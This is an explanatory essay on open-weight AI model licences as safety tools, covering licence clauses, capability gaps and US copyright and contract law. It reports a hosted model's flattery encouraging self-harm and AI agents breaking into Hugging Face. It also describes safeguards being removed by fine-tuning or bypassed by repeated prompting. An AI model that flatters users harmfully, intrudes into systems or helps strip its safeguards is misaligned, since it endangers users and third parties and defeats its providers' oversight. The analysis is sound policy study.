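# Licence terms as a safety instrument for open-weight AI models, and when a provider should decline to release

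## Open weights, licences and the risk that cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Amazon have all published such models. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops and releases the model, usually attaches a licence that permits use on certain conditions. Some licences forbid dangerous uses, such as weapons development. But the provider cannot see what people do with their copies, so these terms work only as far as people choose to follow them or fear the consequences of ignoring them.

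### Downloaded weights and hosted models

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs meet the developers' objective. After that, the weights largely determine how the model behaves.

A developer can publish a model's weights but keep back the training data and code. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), researchers at a Brussels think tank, therefore prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source". Traditional open-source software comes with what others need to inspect and rebuild it, whereas someone who has only a model's weights cannot reproduce the model from scratch.

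*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, describes what someone with a copy of the weights can do. The holder can run the model on a private machine or rented servers without sending any data to the provider. The holder can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new examples, so that it handles a rare language better or stops refusing certain requests. Rounding the weights to shrink the file, removing some of them or merging several models into one requires no new data. All of this typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and the holder can then publish the result for others to download.

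With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. People use the model through a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and every request passes through equipment the provider controls. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who misuse the service. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), none of these controls gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. A filter, for instance, is a separate program that runs beside the model, so even if the provider publishes it with the weights, the user can leave it out.

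A model's training to decline harmful requests is released with its weights, but fine-tuning can undo that training, and sometimes users can get past it without fine-tuning. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave several models hacking tasks for its summer 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning.

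Hosted models can also be abused. Users bypass their safeguards with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and some providers offer fine-tuning through their APIs, which creates a similar vulnerability. But a provider that discovers such abuse can change the service for everyone at once.

### Why nobody can call the weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but every existing copy would keep working as before.

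If a provider deletes published weights from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, anyone who already has a copy can still pass it on. Mistral, a French company, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. However, NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can at least be sent a legal demand.

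The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes between withdrawing a system and recalling it. In the European Commission's online version of *Article 3*, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching further users, while "recall" means getting it back from those who have it or disabling it in their hands. Both definitions concern complete AI systems rather than bare models, but the distinction carries over well enough to open weights, since a provider can stop its own distribution of the weights but cannot recall copies that others already have.

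### Permission on conditions

A licence is a rights holder's permission for others to use a work on stated terms. Open-source software has relied on licences for decades, and the standard ones (MIT, Apache, GPL) set terms for copying and redistribution but do not restrict what the software is used for. Some AI licences also contain use restrictions, which forbid stated uses.

A technical safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests, limits what the model does whether or not the user agrees. A licence leaves the model as capable as it was and tries to influence the user through the prospect of a lawsuit, lost business or a bad reputation. Public law also influences people's behaviour, but legislatures make it, it applies to people who never agreed to it, and police and regulators enforce it at public expense. The provider must do most of the work of enforcing a licence, and must first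 find out that someone has broken it. A licence term against chemical weapons mostly repeats public law, since making a nerve agent is already a crime almost everywhere and carries a prison sentence.

Suppose a software company wants to build a hospital product on an open-weight model whose licence forbids one of the planned functions. Its lawyers read the terms before the launch, its customers want a guarantee that it has the right to use what it sells them, and anyone who sues can identify the company and recover money from it. The company will probably drop the function or choose another model. Now suppose an extortion gang wants to use the same model to help write ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Its members already risk years in prison, so breaching the licence adds almost nothing to their risk, and the provider does not know who they are.

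The real evidence is more limited than these two sketches. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited, and conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them. One alleged violation shows that determined users can ignore a licence term, but not how many others complied, since compliance is rarely reported.

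### What counts as systemic risk

The concern here is the risk of large-scale harm, which the AI Act calls "systemic risk". Under the definition in the European Commission's text, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that build on a model. The definition therefore excludes fraud that any weak model could assist, however common it becomes.

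The Act itself leaves the matter abstract. More concrete guidance comes from a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help providers comply, which the Commission presents in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and published in July 2025. The part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four systemic risks that providers must always consider if they follow the Code:

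- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including the case where a model significantly lowers the barriers for someone who wants to make or use such a weapon.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance through the automated discovery of security flaws in critical infrastructure.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
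- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

Licence terms address some of these risks better than others. Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns normally involve a human wrongdoer, and a licence can at least prohibit what that person does. But loss of control may begin with a well-meaning user who has broken no term.

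The European Commission's chapter also describes features that tend to make a risk systemic, and two of them pose a problem for any safeguard that depends on consent. The harm may be difficult or impossible to reverse, and a small number of actors may be able to cause a disproportionate share of it. If a thousand laboratories respect a ban on weapons work and one group does not, that group could still cause the harm. The same document lists release and distribution strategies, and how easily others can remove a model's guardrails, among the possible sources of systemic risk.

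### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

These questions already matter because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best hosted ones. In the most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) took each leading open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with private models, so the gap to the companies' internal models could be larger.

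Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on how the gap is measured. In a May comparison, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Despite the gap, open models can now do serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue.

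Scores on particular dangerous skills indicate systemic risk better than an overall score does, and the best public measurements are of cyber offence. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, although the simulated network had no active defenders. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October, its successor GLM-5.3 had matched the closed frontier of six to seven months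 earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A separate experiment in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection illustrates that level in practice. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

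AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without those systems' safeguards. The lag is currently perhaps six months.

### What openness is good for

A provider that withholds a model gives up the benefits of open release, which are clearest in research. Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the dangers of open release, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety work.

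Open weights also help protect privacy, because a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without patient files or account data leaving the building. The model stays the same for as long as the user wants, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change or retire it. Open models are often cheaper to run too, which helps attackers as well as other users. At the prices AISI compared, a long run of its network-attack test cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

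NTIA argued in 2024 that open weights bring less wealthy organisations into AI development and spread market power beyond a few large firms. The size of the economic gain is uncertain, and Özcan and colleagues could only infer it from studies of open science and open-source software. But uptake is clear, since Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025.

Defenders of openness also make a security argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, holds that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic who calls this claim overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right about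 different victims, since a technology company with skilled engineers can put a new model to defensive use within hours and most hospitals could not.

NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out doing so later. It based its analysis on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those NTIA considered, but the alternatives already in circulation are too, so marginal risk has to be reassessed for each release.

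A licence with use restrictions appears to keep most of these benefits while reducing some of the danger, at almost no cost to the provider. The first question is how much, if at all, licence terms reduce systemic risk. If they hardly reduce it, the second question is whether a provider may publish the weights when it expects the most dangerous users to ignore its terms and cause intolerable harm.

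## What the licences forbid and whom they address

Restrictive AI licences differ in wording but have much the same parts. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example that adds use restrictions to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The example is for software in general, but developers have since applied the same design to model weights.

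### The parts of a restrictive licence

The specimen begins with acceptance. Anyone who accesses or uses the software accepts the terms by doing so, without signing anything. Next comes the grant, a free and worldwide permission to copy the work, alter it and distribute the results. Copyright law would otherwise reserve these acts for the owner, so the grant is what the provider has to offer and also what it can withdraw. (This assumes that copyright covers weights at all, which some lawyers doubt.)

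Under the use restrictions, users promise not to spread "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", not to make people mistake a machine for a human, and not to imitate someone's face or voice in order to damage their reputation. One restriction also requires users to take countermeasures, including the use of human staff, if they discover that the software is accidentally spreading propaganda.

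The promise covers the user and "any third party subject to Your control". That phrase includes employees but probably not customers who type questions into the user's product, so a company that wants to hold its customers to the same limits has to write those limits into its own terms of service.

The pass-through clause requires anyone who distributes any part of the work to include a complete copy of the licence, so the next recipient receives the same restrictions and the same duty to pass them on. Contractor and colleagues took the idea from the GPL, which uses it to keep software open each time it is redistributed. The clause depends on every distributor attaching the licence.

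If a user breaks a restriction, the provider may end the licence, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and publicise the breach on its website for a year. The specimen licence also lets the provider disable the software through instructions built into it. That power makes sense for some software but hardly for weights, which the holder can run with any compatible program.

Some licences add a duty to update. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. This is one of the few terms that address faults found after release, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has good reason to keep the old version.

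Other limits depend on place. Contractor and colleagues give the example of a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States. Its licence could forbid forecasts for anywhere else because the model performs badly there. Meta's licence for its Llama models also has geographic restrictions, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, a guide to AI licensing for companies.

### From a 2020 proposal to the OpenRAIL family

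Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal in 2020. Developers who worried about misuse then mostly chose between publishing without conditions and holding back, as OpenAI did when it initially released only a small version of its language model GPT-2. Many companies had published ethical guidelines, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow. Each developer could adopt a licence immediately and decide what it would forbid.

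The paper derives its sample clauses from the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, and from factsheets, in which developers list a system's known weaknesses. For instance, an image-captioning model did poorly in low light and always produced a caption, even for objects missing from its training data, so the corresponding clause forbids using it to describe scenes to visually impaired people. Most of the sample clauses guard against deception, unfairness or the use of a model for a job it does badly, and none concerns weapons or other mass harm.

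The proposal grew into a family called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. A ResearchRAIL licence permits research only. An OpenRAIL licence permits any use, alteration and redistribution, commercial or not, provided the use restrictions stay attached. A letter at the end of the name shows what the licence covers, so OpenRAIL-M is for models. SIL AI, which released a model intended to benefit indigenous communities, started from an OpenRAIL-M text but restricted commercial use, and therefore called the result RAIL-M.

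The BigScience project used an OpenRAIL licence for BLOOM, a large multilingual language model. Licences from the same family also cover Stable Diffusion and the programming model StarCoder. Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma. BigScience put its restrictions in the licence itself, while Meta and Google put theirs in separate use policies on their websites.

### Which clauses concern large-scale harm

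The best inventory of these restrictions is *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024), which sorts 77 clauses from seven licences, including those of BLOOM, Llama 2 and Falcon, into 22 kinds. Almost every licence had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most had one on privacy. Only some restricted medical or military uses.

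Few of the 22 kinds of restriction correspond to the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. One covers building or optimising military weapons and helping nuclear proliferation. Another, in the licence written for StarCoder, covers malware. The disinformation clauses overlap with harmful manipulation, although they also apply to a single fake product review. None of the 22 deals with loss of control or mentions chemical or biological weapons by name, though some licences cover these weapons through general bans on illegal activity or on activities that risk death.

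Developers show similar priorities when they choose clauses themselves. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, analysed 308 licences that people had made with a free online generator between March 2024 and May 2025. The generator inserted 10 mandatory clauses and offered 15 optional ones. Users most often chose clauses about deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often those about activities that could cause death or injury. The researchers suggest that people found it hard to imagine how a text-generating model could lead to bodily harm. That may have been a fair judgement for the small projects that made up much of the sample, but it is harder to defend for models that can plan an attack on a corporate network.

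Even where licences cover the same subject, their wording differs. On harassment, the 2025 study quotes these three:

- BigScience forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".
- Llama's policy forbids users to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying.
- Gemma's policy covers "content that may harm or promote the harm of individuals or a group".

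Suppose a satirist uses each model to write a cruel but accurate sketch about a politician. On a literal reading, the sketch breaks the BigScience term because it disparages its subject. It probably does not amount to harassment under Llama's policy. Under Gemma's wording, the answer depends on whether the sketch "may harm" the politician, which is debatable. To measure such differences, the researchers compared the two-word sequences in each pair of licences. Some licences were almost identical, and most shared at least a tenth of these sequences with at least one other.

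Developers also add and remove clauses. Many RAIL licences restrict the use of AI in justice, policing and immigration, but DeepSeek dropped this restriction from its V3 model's licence, as Seth Hays notes in a commentary for CEPA, a US think tank. Tencent, another Chinese company, added a ban on any use that violates the "social ethics and moral standards" of other places, though a user in Berlin or Chicago can hardly know in advance what that prohibits. Hays connects both changes to Chinese government policy. The connection is plausible for Tencent's clause, which resembles a phrase in a Chinese regulation, but weaker for DeepSeek's omission, since the licence for Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, also has fewer clauses than most.

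### Clauses that protect the provider's business

Many licences also contain terms unrelated to safety. Llama 2's licence requires a separate agreement from any company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users, a threshold that only a few of Meta's largest competitors could reach. Llama's terms also forbid using the model to train competing models. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 guide by the law firm Cooley, lists other common conditions, such as limits on commercial use or volume and a duty to display the model's name.

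These terms apply to businesses that a provider can find and sue. Contractor and colleagues argue that use restrictions will largely enforce themselves, because corporate legal departments review the terms of every tool to avoid expensive litigation. This argument is convincing for corporations, but not for the people whom the clauses on weapons and malware mainly concern.

### How many models carry use restrictions

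The two McDuff studies counted licences on Hugging Face, where each model has its own page, or repository, with an optional licence label. In January 2024, 174,163 repositories had a licence: 38.1% used Apache 2.0, 24.0% a RAIL licence and 17.5% MIT. RAIL's share had been 1% in September 2022. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion, whose many altered versions usually carried the original terms. RAIL ranked only fourth by downloads, so the most popular models tended to use other licences.

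The 2025 study covered 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. According to the study, 12.1% of models used licences with use restrictions and 61.5% used open-source ones. These percentages must refer to the licensed repositories, since 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than the number with any licence. About 78,000 repositories therefore had use restrictions, and over a million had no stated licence.

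The absolute number has continued to grow, as McDuff and colleagues say, but the share has roughly halved. The like-for-like fall is slightly larger, because the 2024 figure of 24.0% left out 3,566 repositories under Llama 2's licence, whereas the 2025 study grouped all licences with use restrictions together. Both counts also give a student's experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users.

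Restrictive terms of some kind seem much more common among well-known models than across Hugging Face as a whole, although many of these terms may be commercial. According to TechTarget, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk examined 68 prominent models in May 2026, of which 40 were not closed. Twenty of those counted as "open weights" under a classification that the G7 countries later published, and the other 20 as "weights available", a category whose licences may restrict use.

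Neither type of count shows whether anyone obeys the restrictions. The 2025 study mainly calls for tools that would. Existing programs can scan a company's software for licensed code, but they detect only that the code is present, not how the company uses it. If a model's licence bans weapons use, a scan would give the same result on a chemistry teacher's disk as on a poisoner's. The researchers mention that fingerprints hidden in a model and watermarks in its output could provide a basis for tracking, and that people could report violations in public forums. They also warn that without such tools, developers may become cynical about the licences.

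### Permissive licences and the releases of 2026

The alternative is a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. The 166-word MIT licence requires users to keep the copyright notice and accept that the work comes without a warranty. Apache 2.0 adds rules on intellectual property and requires users to note their changes, but they can release an altered model under different terms.

Both licences predate open-weight models and fit them imperfectly. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for models, data and weights. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so users don't have to know which of these applies to a file of weights. Nvidia, which used to write its own licence terms, has adopted it.

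Several providers have switched between permissive and restrictive licences. Stable Diffusion began with use restrictions, moved to an open-source licence and then returned to restrictions. DeepSeek V3 had use restrictions, but the company released its next major model, R1, under the MIT licence. TechTarget reports that more recent DeepSeek models also use MIT. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page, but chose a less permissive licence for Large 4 ten months later.

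Two reports by a German AI news site, KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) and KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), describe the terms of the two most recent models in this table:

| Model | Licence | Use restrictions | What must accompany a copy | Access to the weights | Who needs a separate contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon's own | Yes | The full licence, including the use policy | Free download | Hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million a year |
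| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Adapted MIT | None | The licence notice | Public, on Hugging Face | Any company in the model-hosting business |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | The licence and notices | Public, on Hugging Face | Nobody |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | None | The licence notice | Public, on Hugging Face | Nobody |

Ergo has the most restrictive terms of the four. Its use policy forbids fraud, attacking other people's systems and deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. Anyone who uses it for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters must provide human oversight, test the system and inform its users. Amazon also states that it neither designed nor tested Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, which leaves that risk with whoever builds the product. Amazon released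 the model on 1 December, and the next day KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards circumvented were circulating on Hugging Face, in breach of the licence.

Large 4's licence has a different, commercial purpose. Companies that sell access to models need Mistral's permission for any commercial use of it, whatever their size, while everyone else may use it for anything. The licence defines these companies partly by whether their customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", and KIberblick notes that it does not specify when a product gives customers that control. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, are also partly commercial. They require a separate agreement above $20 million in group revenue, and very large products must display the model's name.

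Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. The licence does not forbid such attacks, however. Someone who runs the model on rented hardware to break into computer networks does not breach it, although a European cloud company that offers the model to its customers without a contract does. The attacker is still committing a crime, and Mistral may reasonably have decided that a licence term would add nothing. If so, it shares the doubts of many critics of use restrictions.

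### The objection from open source

The open-source movement has long held that a licence should not restrict the purposes for which people use software. The Open Source Definition, the movement's standard for licences, rules out discrimination against persons or groups and against "fields of endeavor", such as business, genetics or defence. The first of the four freedoms in the older free-software tradition is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. An OpenRAIL licence fails both tests because it restricts use, however generous its other terms are. The open-source label also has legal consequences, since the EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

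The licence for JSON, a format for exchanging data between computers, is a well-known test case. It was a standard permissive licence with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues themselves treat it as a warning. Almost nobody believes their own work is evil, so the sentence stops almost no one, but it still disqualifies the licence as open source.

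More specific clauses avoid that vagueness but cause other difficulties for companies careful enough to read them. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that restrictive AI licences are mostly unfamiliar, one-off texts whose elaborate restrictions are hard to interpret, even when they are well intended. These licences are also hard to combine with others. GPL version 3 forbids further restrictions, so a developer cannot put use restrictions on software that contains code under that licence. A product built from several restricted models will probably have to satisfy the strictest terms of each.

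The designers of RAIL reply that their licences are an alternative to secrecy as well as to full openness, because a developer who fears misuse and has only permissive licences available may publish nothing. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had adopted use restrictions, and a common theme was the tension between wanting to share a model and worrying about its uses. All four had already chosen this kind of licence, so the interviews show that the motive exists but not how common it is. The RAIL designers also stress that they want use restrictions to be optional. To reduce confusion, they propose a standard set of clauses from which developers can choose, much as Creative Commons does for photographs and text.

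The objection is stronger against some clauses than others. A ban on using a model in policing or immigration excludes whole occupations, including people who might use it to find wrongful convictions. A ban on making nerve agents excludes no field that an open-source developer would want to defend, but it mostly repeats criminal law. The terms that add most to existing law therefore often restrict legitimate work, while those aimed at catastrophic misuse add little, and only if a court would enforce them.

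## Whether the terms bind in law

A provider that wants a court to enforce a use restriction can rely on copyright or on contract. Copyright can be enforced against anyone who copies the work, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that under US law providers probably own no copyright in their weights, and that courts may refuse to enforce some of the contracts they use instead.

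### Whether anyone owns the weights

US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office announced in 2023 that it would not register material that a machine had produced without a person's creative control. It compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client who tells a painter what to show but leaves the painter to decide how to show it. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had named a machine as a picture's only author.

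Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the training data, model design and training method, but nobody chooses the individual weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts billions of them automatically, so the engineers' influence over any single weight is at least as indirect as a prompter's influence over a single brushstroke in a generated image.

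Weights may also fall outside copyright because they are functional. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and a set of weights is arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

One argument for copyright in model weights is that they resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. US courts have protected object code since the 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it, and someone who downloads weights copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of a text that programmers wrote, and that weights have no such source text.

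A provider might instead claim copyright in something that goes into the model or comes with it. It could claim the selection of training data, but US law protects a selection only if it is creative, and taking almost everything on the web is not. Copyright probably covers the program that runs the model, but users can run most open weights with other software. The provider could also argue that the model has memorised texts the provider owns, so the weights are partly a copy of them. AI companies are unlikely to argue this, because authors and publishers are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their works.

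Meta relied on copyright in 2023 when it sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

If the weights have no owner, the licence loses most of its legal force, because nobody needs permission to copy them. Models with restrictive licences may then be more open than their providers intended.

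### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found that a provider held copyright in its weights, breaking a use restriction would not necessarily infringe that copyright. The restriction may be a condition, which limits the permission the licence grants, or a covenant, which is a promise that accompanies the permission. Someone who copies in breach of a condition does so without permission and therefore infringes, but someone who breaks a covenant still has permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract. An infringement claim is more valuable to the owner because it does not depend on any agreement and because, for works registered in time, US law allows set damages without proof of loss.

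Open-source lawyers rely on *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a free software project for controlling model trains. A company copied some of its files into a commercial product without crediting the authors or marking its changes, both of which the licence required. The licence gave permission "provided that" users did these things, and the appeals court treated them as conditions. Jacobsen could therefore sue for infringement, although he charged nothing for the software.

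*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a bot, sold by MDY, that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms forbade. Blizzard, the game's owner, argued that players who used the bot infringed its copyright because running the game copies it into the computer's memory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that breaching a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. The ban on bots concerned how people played, so breaking it was only a breach of contract.

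A ban on using a model for weapons or malware resembles the ban on bots in *MDY*, because it concerns what people do with a copy they already have. A lawyer can draft the licence so that permission lasts only while the user complies, but under *MDY* that wording alone is not enough to make a breach copyright infringement. The pass-through clause is more likely to support an infringement claim, because it governs distribution. A ban on removing safeguards might also support one, at least where the user removes them by fine-tuning, which produces an altered copy. Perversely, a provider would have a better infringement claim against a student who reposts the model without its licence file than against a gang that keeps the file and uses the model to write ransomware.

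### Agreement at the gate and beyond it

Licence terms can bind as a contract without copyright, but only if the user agrees to them. US courts judge agreement by how a website presents its terms. Under the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, terms that users must click to accept normally bind them, while terms merely posted somewhere on the site do not. A notice beside a sign-in button that continuing means accepting the terms falls in between. Henderson and Lemley consider these tests easy to pass, and the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion pass them by requiring a click.

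A gated download gives the provider good evidence against the person who clicked to accept, provided that person gave a real name. An open download page gives weaker evidence, because the licence is typically one text file among several and a programmer can fetch the weights with a single command without opening it. The specimen licence of Contractor and colleagues treats use itself as acceptance, but that hardly helps the provider if the user had no reasonable notice of the clause. In January 2024 a federal court in California refused to apply Meta's terms to Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

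The terms are even less likely to bind people who get the model from someone other than the provider. Researchers regularly re-upload models under different terms or none, and anyone who downloads such a copy has made no agreement with the original provider. US courts have sometimes enforced terms that come with software and appear on each new user's screen. Weights don't display terms, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that the terms will bind each new holder.

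Careful drafting could close part of this gap. In January 2023 the software lawyer Kyle Mitchell found, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, that the OpenRAIL-M licence requires distributors to include its restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms but does not specify who may enforce them. The enforcer could be the distributor, the original developer or the people harmed by the misuse.

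Under another sentence, distributors must "require" their users "to comply". Mitchell points out that it lacks the word "agree", which lawyers read as the sign of a contract. It is also unclear whether "require" means sending a warning, threatening to sue or actually suing, and he says he could argue it both ways. He thinks a stronger licence would make users agree expressly, oblige distributors to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and allow victims to sue. These changes would settle what the licence means, but they would not bind a person who received the weights without it.

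### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, contract law is state law and copyright law is federal. The Copyright Act displaces, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption often extends to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress chose to leave facts, ideas and methods free to copy, and companies could otherwise restrict that copying by contract. The Act may therefore preempt a provider's contract terms even if copyright does not protect its weights.

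Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a buyer had put the contents of a CD-ROM telephone directory online, despite a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, enforced the licence because a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow this approach.

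The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim was really about copying, so federal copyright law preempted it. Henderson and Lemley place the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, on the same side.

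Some judges also ask whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the aims of copyright law, a test called conflict preemption. In 2024 X, the social network, sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup rejected the claims because X would otherwise create "its own private copyright system" for posts that belonged to its users. He distinguished X's mass terms, which nobody negotiates, from a contract between two sophisticated companies. He also accepted that state privacy laws would not be preempted, since they serve a different purpose.

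Licence terms that forbid training competing models fare worst under these tests, according to Henderson and Lemley. They control copying and adaptation directly, may break competition law, and come from companies that defend their own training on other people's work as fair use. Non-commercial terms are somewhat safer. Responsible-use terms have the best chance because a ban on malware, for example, protects public safety, an element that a copyright claim lacks.

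Henderson and Lemley give the example of a group that runs a disinformation campaign by pasting ChatGPT's answers into social media. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the campaign's purpose and the damage to its reputation, not to the copying. They think judges should and probably will give weight to such reasons. But they expect vague terms to face difficulties, and if other judges adopt Alsup's approach, even responsible-use terms could face serious challenges. The narrow clauses on malware and weapons are therefore the most likely to survive preemption, although they are unlikely to succeed as conditions of a copyright licence.

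A California trial court has given some support to enforcing licence terms as a contract. In December 2023 it considered a claim that the television maker Vizio had broken the GPL, which requires distributors to share source code. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports the court's finding that federal copyright law did not preempt the contract claim.

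### What a claimant could win

Damages for breach of contract compensate the claimant's own loss. If someone uses a free model to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital, and the provider can at best claim harm to its reputation. A licence could set a sum payable for each breach, but US courts generally refuse to enforce it if it is a penalty rather than compensation.

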